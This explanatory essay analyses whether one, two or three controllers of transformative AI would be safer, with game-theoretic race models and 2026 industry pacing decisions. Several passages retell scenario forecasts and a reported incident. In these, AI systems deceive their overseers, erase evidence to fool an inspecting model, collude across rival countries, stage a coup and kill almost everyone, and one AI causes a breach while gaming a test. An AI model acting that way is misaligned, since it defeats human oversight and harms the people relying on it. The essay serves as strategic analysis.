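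The study's estimate sounds more alarming than nonplus's because it covers five years instead of a century, but it also uses a much broader definition of catastrophe, which included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm to institutions on the scale of a global democratic collapse. So an expert could expect a catastrophe from power centralisation without expecting anyone to rule the world. Even with those steps, the panel gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, which suggests that the threshold was fairly easy to reach.

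The results are averages, so a minority with high estimates can raise them a lot. If 80 of 100 experts answered 2% and the other 20 answered 50%, the average would be 11.6%, although most of the panel thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also note that experts may have had different harms in mind for the same risk, or focused on financial losses because these were easier to quantify.

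## How would one, two and three controllers differ?

A single controller of transformative AI could end the arms race, but nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. Two controllers could check each other, though each would have a reason to try to eliminate the other. With three, the weaker parties could ally against the strongest, or two could turn on the third.

The table compares the three worlds. It assumes that the controllers are independent, which isn't true if, for example, one government can command all of them.

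| | One controller | Two controllers | Three controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check a controller? | Only people inside it | Its rival, if the rival has similar AI and can see enough | Both rivals, unless one of them joins in the cheating |
| Do agreements hold? | It can enforce other people's agreements, but nobody can enforce its own promises | While neither expects to win outright | While no party, and no pair, expects to win outright |
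| How does a technical failure spread? | Through every important system at once | Within one side first, unless both share the flaw | Within one side first, unless the others share the flaw |
| Can outsiders bargain? | Only with the controller | They can seek a better offer from its rival | They have two alternatives, unless the three collude |

### The case for a singleton

Bostrom argues that only a singleton may be able to solve some coordination problems. In an arms race, every state might prefer that all of them spent less on weapons, but a state that disarms alone puts itself in danger. An authority that could enforce a limit on everyone would remove the reason to race. Space settlement is another example, since competing colonists in a model by the economist Robin Hanson use up resources in the rush to arrive first. Bostrom also worries that evolution may favor people or machines that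 multiply fastest but that nobody would want to inherit the world. A singleton could change which of them succeed.

A singleton might even prevent extreme inequality, if people created it before anyone had a decisive lead. The first state to get superintelligence could keep most of the world's resources for itself, whereas a singleton that already existed could share them more evenly. This argument supports a singleton that many parties negotiate in advance, but not letting the winner of a race become one.

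A singleton could allow as much variety in how people live as a liberal democracy does, or it could be a machine that guaranteed security and did so little else that people hardly noticed it.

### Who would correct its mistakes?

A country that adopts a ruinous economic system today may fall behind its competitors. Its people can emigrate, foreign technology can enter, and its reformers can point to neighbours who live better. Other states may invade. Bostrom acknowledges that none of this would help under a bad singleton, because there would be no other states. With good enough surveillance, the singleton might also prevent any challenge from within, and so last forever.

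A good singleton could preserve a variety of societies so that people still had better examples to copy. But it could end that variety whenever it liked, so this protection depends on the singleton being good. Ramez Naam's *Two AI futures to choose from* argues similarly that with one all-powerful AI, safety depends on impeccable design, while with many AI systems it depends on their ability to check one another. Naam thinks history favours the second approach.

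Courts and elections might still restrain a singleton from inside, but in an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar doubted that checks which evolved over centuries to work at human speed would carry over to AI. Competition between developers is another check. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* points out that competitors have a reason to scrutinise each other's systems, and that teams within a single project might keep racing each other. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning about a single project, still concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

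Several powers could still form a singleton later, while a secure singleton might never break up, which is a reason to wait before forming one. But waiting is safe only if the powers meanwhile avoid a catastrophic war, which might also be irreversible. Waiting may also be impossible. Forethought argues that in a fast enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would decide by itself whether to give power back to anyone else.

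### When does keeping the peace pay?

Suppose, as an illustration, that n equally strong parties control transformative AI. If they all keep the peace, each gets 1/n of the world's resources. Any of them can instead attempt a breakout, which means racing ahead to win outright. A breakout wins everything with probability p and otherwise leaves the party with nothing. Keeping the peace pays if:

p ≤ 1/n

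With two parties, a breakout is worth attempting once its chance of success passes 50%. With three, the threshold falls to 33%, because each party has less to lose and more to win.

This assumes that having everything is twice as good as having half. Few people with half of everything would risk it on a coin toss to win the other half. If value instead grows with the square root of a party's share, half the resources are worth about 71% as much as all of them (√(1/2)), and the limits rise.

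| Parties | Share of each in peacetime | Highest p at which peace pays | The same, with square-root values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Three | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Three parties look less stable than two in the table, but a breakout is probably harder against two opponents than against one. If the attacker has to beat them separately, with the same chance q each time, it wins everything with probability q². Without square-root values, peace is then at least as good as attacking as long as q is no more than √(1/3), or about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for one opponent. The second opponent doesn't make a breakout harder if a single breakthrough would disable both.

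Peace is worth less to a party that doubts it will last. Suppose each of two parties thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will eventually break out and win. Peace is then worth 80% of half the resources, or 0.4 of the total, so a party that values resources in proportion to their quantity would attack if its chance of success were above 0.4. Its rival can work this out, and so has more reason to fear an attack. Deterrence and sabotage make attacking less attractive by lowering the chance of success or destroying part of the prize. If a breakout would ruin half of what it won, neither of two parties could gain by attempting one, and with three parties the chance of success needed to justify an attempt would double to 0.67.

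### Why the threat of punishment may fail

Rivals often cooperate without a binding agreement because they can punish each other later. Suppose a few AI companies can make a total of $6 billion a month by keeping their prices high. If one undercuts the others, it takes the whole $6 billion for a month, and then a price war leaves none of them with any profit.

Two colluding companies would each make $3 billion a month. If one cheated, it would gain an extra $3 billion once and lose $3 billion in every later month, so its losses would cancel the gain after one month. With three companies, the cheater would gain $4 billion and lose $2 billion a month, so this would take two months. Two companies can therefore collude more easily than three, but either group might manage it, perhaps without discussing prices. Their customers would then have little more bargaining power than customers of a monopoly.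 The steep price cuts of 2026 suggest that the leading AI companies are not colluding so far.

Punishment works in this example because the other companies are still there the next month, whereas nobody is left to punish the winner of a successful breakout. Caring more about the future doesn't help either. It gives companies more reason to keep prices high, but in the breakout bargain the parties are competing for the future itself. If that future is worth V, peace gives each party V/n and a breakout gives p × V on average, so the size of V doesn't affect which is better.

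The parties could restore the threat of punishment if they noticed a breakout early. A party that secretly built one forbidden data centre might then lose access to chips or trade long before it could win. Inspections don't have to be perfect for this to work. A hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former compute could do research only about 5% as fast, according to *AI 2027*, a pair of fictional scenarios written as forecasts. Over many years, though, even this slow research would give an advantage to whoever hid chips better.

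### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the scenario *AI 2027* by trying to predict what would happen next at each step, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. The scenario splits into two endings in October 2027, when an American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

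In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down, and OpenBrain later shuts off Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the president transfers most of the compute of five other US companies to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The leaders of those companies join an enlarged committee of 10 to 20 people, roughly half from business and half from government.

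This committee is a single controller with internal checks. All the members must approve any change to the AI's rules, and each can read the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly get its help in a plot. These checks partly work. Before the 2028 election, the committee gives both main parties the same access to AI, because some members believe in fair elections and others fear that a colleague would expose them.

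Nobody outside the committee could have forced it to do this. *AI 2027* predicts that the members must eventually either give up their power or use AI to end democracy, and finds both plausible. If the members turned against each other, AI would no longer serve just one side, and Congress could gain real influence. But some members might refuse to give up power for fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes.

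Meanwhile, China's model, DeepCent-2, which does not share its government's goals, secretly contacts the American model, Safer-4. They agree to divide the resources of space according to their strength, with most going to Safer-4. To enforce the deal, they design a new AI called Consensus-1 and chips that can run nothing else. Once most chips in both countries are replaced with these, neither government could attack the other without first winning a civil war against its own machines.

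Consensus-1 solves the breakout problem by making p very small. It also closely resembles the machine Bostrom imagined, which guarantees security and otherwise stays in the background. A bargain between two controllers therefore produces something like a singleton. China's leaders believe they have signed an ordinary peace treaty, and in 2030 a coup organised by the AI systems overthrows them.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. The American and Chinese systems create Consensus-1 in this version too, but neither serves people any longer. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The two governments had relied on their AI to protect them from each other, but the AI systems had found it more useful to cooperate. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues call both these systems and the committee in the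 other ending "Conditioners", C. S. Lewis's word for rulers able to shape all later generations as they please.

The scenarios are useful for working out how such a bargain could be enforced, but they are weak evidence that anyone will make one. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the slowdown ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions, and they don't recommend it. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since published a plan it does recommend, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

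### What a third controller adds

If one party has 40% of the power and two others have 30% each, the weaker two can join to restrain the strongest, whereas the weaker party in a 55 to 45 split has nobody to join. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, sees such coalitions as a natural obstacle to any AI that tries to dominate the rest, much as states have combined against a rising power. But coalitions take time to form, and if a three-month lead made one party's AI eight times as able, that party might win before its rivals could combine.

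Two allies can also attack the third party. In the breakout bargain, eliminating it would give each of them half the world instead of a third. If failure would leave them with nothing, the attack is worthwhile once its chance of success passes 67%, or 82% if each party values its share at the share's square root. Two parties attacking one may well have odds that good. As in a larger alliance, though, a party that expected to be the next victim might refuse to join. A party that relies on an ally for protection must also worry that the ally will change sides.

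The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reworks *AI 2027* with three American companies only a month apart. When a leaked memo raises fears about the leading company's model, the other two companies merge. The president then transfers most of the leading company's compute to the merged company, so within weeks the United States goes from three controllers to one.

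Agent-4, the leader's model, has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and has allied with China's best model. Neither model can beat the Americans alone. According to the scenario, the best policy for each would be to "cooperate while advantageous, then defect once I can unilaterally seize power". They guard against defection by combining their operations so thoroughly that neither can do without the other.

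In the final settlement, China's model gets half of space, and Agent-4 and the American side get a quarter each, although the Americans would probably have won a war. The illustration above helps explain why they might accept this, since a party with square-root values and a 50% chance of winning everything would be just willing to take a guaranteed quarter (√0.25 = 0.5). The Americans had better odds, but they also wanted to avoid the deaths a war would cause. Caution makes it easier to keep the peace, but it lets less cautious rivals demand more.

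This scenario also ends with Consensus-1. Its author tried two other endings and ran into problems with both, but had taken the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the scenarios do not support it independently. Kokotajlo found the events a little too fast and too optimistic, but said similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

A third party also makes an agreement more work to verify. Two parties need two sets of inspections, one in each direction, while three need six because each party inspects the other two. But each party then has two others watching it. If each inspector has a 90% chance of finding a hidden project, a cheat escapes one inspector 10% of the time but two independent ones only 1% of the time. The benefit shrinks if each inspector leaves the work to the other, or if the cheat offers one of them a share of the winnings.

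Having more parties also creates more chances for one of them to attack. Suppose each party has a 2% chance every year of finding an opening that tempts it to attack. Over 20 years, the chance that at least one party finds such an opening is 55% with two parties and 70% with three.

### Systems that share the same flaws

Suppose each controller's AI has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw, such as goals its makers did not intend. For the last column of the table, suppose also that half of this risk comes from a single cause that would affect every system.

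| Controllers | At least one flawed, if flaws are independent | All flawed, if flaws are independent | All flawed, if half the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 19% | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 27% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

If a sound system can contain a flawed one, the danger is limited to cases where every system is flawed, so a second controller helps a great deal. But every extra controller adds to the risk if one flawed system can do irreparable damage by itself. The AI Futures Project scenario gives reasons for both views. A sound system can truthfully argue that it can be trusted, and people will support it if they believe it. A flawed one can break laws without asking permission and choose whatever kind of attack is hardest to stop.

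The case for several controllers is weaker if their AI systems share flaws, and a third system then adds almost nothing to the protection that a second provides. Cotra expects the AI systems that run different countries' armed forces to be trained in broadly similar ways, and theft and imitation would make them more alike. In the three-company scenario, China's best model starts as a retrained copy of a stolen American one. Diffusion helps followers catch up, but a follower that copies the leader's model may copy its flaws too.

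One company's AI could still inspect another's, but the results might be inconclusive. In the same scenario, the US government has Agent-4 and a competitor's model test each other for a week. The competitor's model becomes increasingly confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is dangerous. But Agent-4 is more capable, has already removed the worst evidence from its own records, and casts suspicion on the other model. The human experts find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but by then the Chinese have their copy.

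Trying to keep several companies level would also have drawbacks. Cotra notes that a closer race leaves less room for safety work, and that a precise balance would be hard to engineer.

### Whom can outsiders bargain with?

Countries without advanced AI have little to offer a single controller that does not need their workers or markets. They do better when two controllers want their support. In the three-company scenario, Agent-4 offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. The United States responds by setting aside 15% of its AI compute for countries that agree to inspections and giving its closest allies limited votes on the most important decisions, neither of which these countries had before Agent-4's offer.

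More than a dozen countries, including India and Brazil, reject the American offer because it would leave them still dependent on the United States for access. They run Agent-4 in their own data centres instead, and some let it control their weapons. This gives Agent-4 the strength to negotiate for a quarter of space. It tells the governments that host it about the public arms treaty but not the rest of the deal.

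## Does a winner-take-all race make AI less safe?

In most models of the AI race, developers take more risks when only the winner gets the prize, and adding developers increases the risk-taking. A bigger lead makes the race safer in the best-known model, but only because the leader uses it to be more cautious. Anthropic did something like this in November 2026, when it put off training its next AI model by at least six weeks. Forecasters expected the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

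### How much caution a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's level of caution is the probability of avoiding a disaster that ruins everyone, so if the winner chooses 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

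A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the teams' enmity, or how much each minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. A winner-take-all contest pushes e towards 1 because second place is worth little.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses caution s, the follower can let it win, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower. Or the follower can win the race by cutting its own caution to just under s − d, which is worth about s − d. It has no reason to overtake as long as:

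s × (1 − e) ≥ s − d, which means s ≤ d ÷ e

The leader wants to be as cautious as it can without losing, so it chooses d ÷ e, or 1 if d ÷ e is larger than 1.

| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's caution | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

If the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader's caution is 0.4, the follower could win with a caution of just under 0.2. Losing is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it, so it doesn't try to win. If the leader's caution were 0.6, the follower could win with a caution of almost 0.4, while losing would be worth only 0.3, so it would try to win.

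In this model, a larger lead makes the race safer, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to keep control of AI spread out. Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. However, the model doesn't imply that leaders should keep all their technology to themselves. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technology or merging into joint projects. Sharing would shrink both the lead (d) and enmity (e), so d ÷ e could rise or fall.

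### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table uses their formulas, with every capability between 0 and 1 equally likely and an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
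| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When everyone's capability is known, this is because the average gap between the top two teams falls from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five, leaving the leader less room for caution. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

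A surprising finding is that the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when taking a risk would help it win. Whether it's safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on how much they mind losing. AI companies today know their own capability and part of their rivals', since they can test one another's public models but not the internal ones.

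### What if the assumptions are wrong?

Caution may not always slow a team down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. Customers pay for reliable models, and good security protects a lead from theft. If caution slowed a team only half as much, the leader could be twice as cautious. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its caution would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. Research that reduces how much caution slows a team can therefore do as much good as a longer lead. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) concludes that investing in prevention is no longer enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly.

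The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. Suppose instead that a failure ruins only the team responsible, and its rival then finishes the work safely. The follower now has a reason to wait for the leader to fail, and the leader's caution can rise to:

(1 + d) ÷ (1 + e) = 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8

The chance of failure falls from 60% to 20%. A botched product launch might work like this, but an AI that nobody could control would not. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in a game with this milder kind of risk. An unsafe move advances a company by 1.5 steps instead of 1, and only the winner risks a setback. The models tended to follow extreme policies, while people varied more, which is reason to doubt that real developers will all behave as one formula predicts.

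The most doubtful assumption is that leaders use their lead to be more careful. In the model, a lead has no other use. A real company could use the time to earn money or increase its lead, and a government could use it to seek military dominance. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has the same two-month lead in both endings, but its committee slows down in only one.

A lead may also disappear before anyone can use it. An article in Lawfare argues that an AI arms race has no finish line and that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up often helps its rivals catch up. If no one can win outright, losing a round does less harm and enmity should be lower. But developers act on what they believe about the prize, and they may wrongly believe that someone can win outright.

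### Later models of the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once. *To regulate or not* (2019) models many rounds, in which unsafe teams move faster but may earn nothing if they are caught. Economists began studying the subject seriously in 2026, and several treated caution as something that uses scarce resources.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each company divides its resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, the industry puts a larger share into speed and the danger rises. Beyond a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it "may as well participate".

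For example, consider a company that expects its rivals to build AGI whatever it does, with a 40% chance of a catastrophe that would cost it $200 billion. If it stays out, its expected loss is $80 billion. If it joins, it has a 50% chance of winning, and winning would earn it $100 billion if there is no catastrophe. Joining therefore adds an expected gain of 60% × 50% × $100 billion = $30 billion and reduces its expected loss to $50 billion, so it joins. This assumes that its entry doesn't make the catastrophe more likely, and a company that wants to join might be biased toward believing that.

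*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for laboratories to race. Arriving early wins a prize, and each laboratory bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's scenario, three laboratories racing at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way.

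In this scenario, a laboratory that delays by a month loses about 0.25% of its expected value because profits arrive later, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. If it waits alone, it reduces the accumulated hazard by only a third as much as if all three laboratories waited. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points. If a common rule made them all wait, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough, because no laboratory would become less likely to win.

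| Arrangement | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project example and chose the strength of the contest to fit them, so the row for three racing laboratories is an assumption, and the comparisons are more informative. Averaged over two ways of doing the calculation, the contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead. In this model, a winner-take-all prize therefore causes a large part, but not all, of the added risk from racing.

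In Gan's model, requiring each laboratory to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk only to 54%, because the laboratories race harder. Publishing every discovery immediately would work better, since no laboratory could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But the model leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals could read the discoveries too.

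### Would greater danger stop the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers might not slow down even if they became convinced that the race was very dangerous. A company deciding whether to go first compares going first with letting its rival do so. If it faces the same risk of catastrophe either way, that risk doesn't affect its decision, however large it is.

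Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by modelling two companies that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety knowledge improves steadily, and a disaster can happen only while the best AI is ahead of it. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and they can sustain a slower pace. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. A leader that paces itself gets a certain distance ahead of what is safe, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up.

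The two models differ mainly in whether a company's restraint changes the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it does, because the danger depends on how far the leader has advanced. Restraint would do little good if a rival were about to build the same system anyway.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, however, found that knowledge of rivals increases the danger, because in a single race, a team that knows a rival is close is tempted to gamble. In a longer race, companies can watch each other and slow down together. The leading companies have released competing models for years, so the case for openness is probably stronger than Armstrong's older model suggests. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds that when the danger is high, each company wants to stop only if its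 rivals do. If companies can't observe one another well, each may keep going in the hope that its rivals stop first.

### Does racing to superintelligence defeat its own purpose?

Governments may race for security instead of profit. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that this prospect is a reason not to race.

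If superintelligence would leave a rival defenceless, the rival has good reason to attack the project building it before it succeeds. Even if the project survives, its makers might lose control of a system that can defeat any army. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if AI improved extremely fast, since slower progress would give others time to catch up or intervene. But very fast progress leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. And if control succeeds, the few people who command the system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, so a democracy that won the race could still lose its democratic government.

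*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) builds on this argument and adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other will, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

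A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Restraint is better if p is above 1/9, so a state needs very little trust in its rival. But this result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back. If it were more than 10, racing would always be better. People who want to win the race generally think that their country could control superintelligence and would use it well, so they are in effect assigning a much higher payoff to winning alone.

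Katzke and Futerman give another example of why states might race anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if the United States builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. If inspections could bring the chance of China building it below 10%, they would hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

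### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They say competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

Companies have sometimes slowed down after a scare. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An AI system had caused the breach while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that such temporary changes were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead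 of ad hoc decisions.

In February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited that decision when it published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, and The Next Web reported that they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Race models can explain how a company could sincerely fear AI and still race to build it. They don't show that Anthropic had to drop its commitments, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible promise to go slowly should lead competitors to slow down too.

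On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), and six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

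*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay. If the estimate is right, Anthropic lost little by delaying, so the delay is weak evidence that the company would give up a lead when doing so would seriously hurt it. The delay could still be valuable if it produces better security, which would also protect later models.

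Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that these repeated 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days in total. Waiting 60 days each time would delay it by only 126 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

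OpenAI wants restraint that would bind its competitors too. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to AI's abilities. The Next Web reported that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A shared limit would let OpenAI slow down without losing ground to companies that also accepted it, but the proposal doesn't cover what OpenAI would do if others refused.

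Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states, which might refuse to join one, must not build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop, though, if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei himself puts the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so even a careful leader couldn't spend years on safety without losing it. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed.

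### Would fewer developers be safer?

If there were fewer developers, each would have fewer rivals to fear, and they would find it easier to reach an agreement. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and then give them more resources, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. A cautious public project could also help by encouraging private companies to slow down.

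But mergers can change how much the remaining rivals mind losing. Suppose three American companies with an enmity of 0.5 are racing one another, capabilities again vary between 0 and 1, and everyone knows them. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 53% chance of disaster. If the three merged into a national project and raced a Chinese one, with an enmity of 1 between them, the chance of disaster would rise to 67%, even with one fewer team. The merger would reduce the danger only if it gave the American project a much longer lead and the project used that lead for safety.

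A developer without rivals might not be careful enough either. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a company that pays for only part of the harm its AI causes. Suppose an unsafe release would do $100 billion of damage and the company would have to pay $20 billion of it. Others would bear the remaining $80 billion, four times the company's share. The company's interests would match society's only if its customers also gained four times as much from a safe release as it earned in profit. If they gained less, the company would be too eager to release, even as a monopolist.

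Choi and colleagues also warn that a fault in one of a few widely used systems could disrupt many industries at once. With a single developer, users would have no competitor's system to switch to. Having several developers offers less protection if their systems are similar. In this model, similarity also makes a hasty release more likely, because a company whose AI turns out to be safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, and so has more to gain from getting to market first. Companies may also delay too long, each waiting for the other to test the technology on the public, so that useful products arrive too late.

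Reducing the number of developers is also a weak substitute for an agreement. In Gan's scenario, going from three racing laboratories to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while a common rule for all three lowers it to 6%. The rule would also keep three developers who could check one another's work. But 18 months of progress would take almost six years under the rule, so it would have to bind China as well.

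## What would everyone else lose or gain?

The controllers of transformative AI could probably afford to make everyone else rich. But they would no longer need other people's work, taxes or obedience, so other people would have little power to insist on a share. How bad that would be depends on what the controllers want and on whether anyone could ever replace them.

### Why governments and companies need people

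About 60% of US output is paid to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy serves people fairly well because people do most of the work and most of the buying. Strikes and boycotts also push businesses to serve people, but shops sell coffee, for example, mainly because customers want it and earn the wages to buy it.

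Governments depend on workers, soldiers and willing citizens too. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that this dependence led states to build schools and extend political rights. They add that autocratic governments' investment in education in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later.

Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's education, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $150,000 in taxes. If AI competes for the same jobs and the education adds only $100,000 to earnings, the government gets back $30,000 and loses $70,000. Voters might still demand good schools, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to fund them.

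Nobody has to plan any of this. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues also use a simple model to show that wages could rise for years as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them. Workers might therefore feel secure until they had almost no bargaining power left.

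The controllers could lose power in the same way. If AI systems draft the laws, choose the investments and explain the options, a ruler may approve decisions without understanding them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI system does what its operator asks, because nobody has asked them to keep people in charge overall.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Millions of people who lost their jobs might vote to interrupt that progress. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, also points out that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments. Which side is right probably depends on how early people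 act, since they have the most leverage while employers still need them.

### What oil states suggest

Some governments already depend very little on their people's work. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a future AI economy to a rentier state, which is funded mainly by income from a resource such as oil. Its rulers can pay for an army and a palace without an educated population. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken people's position more than oil does, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and oil eventually runs out.

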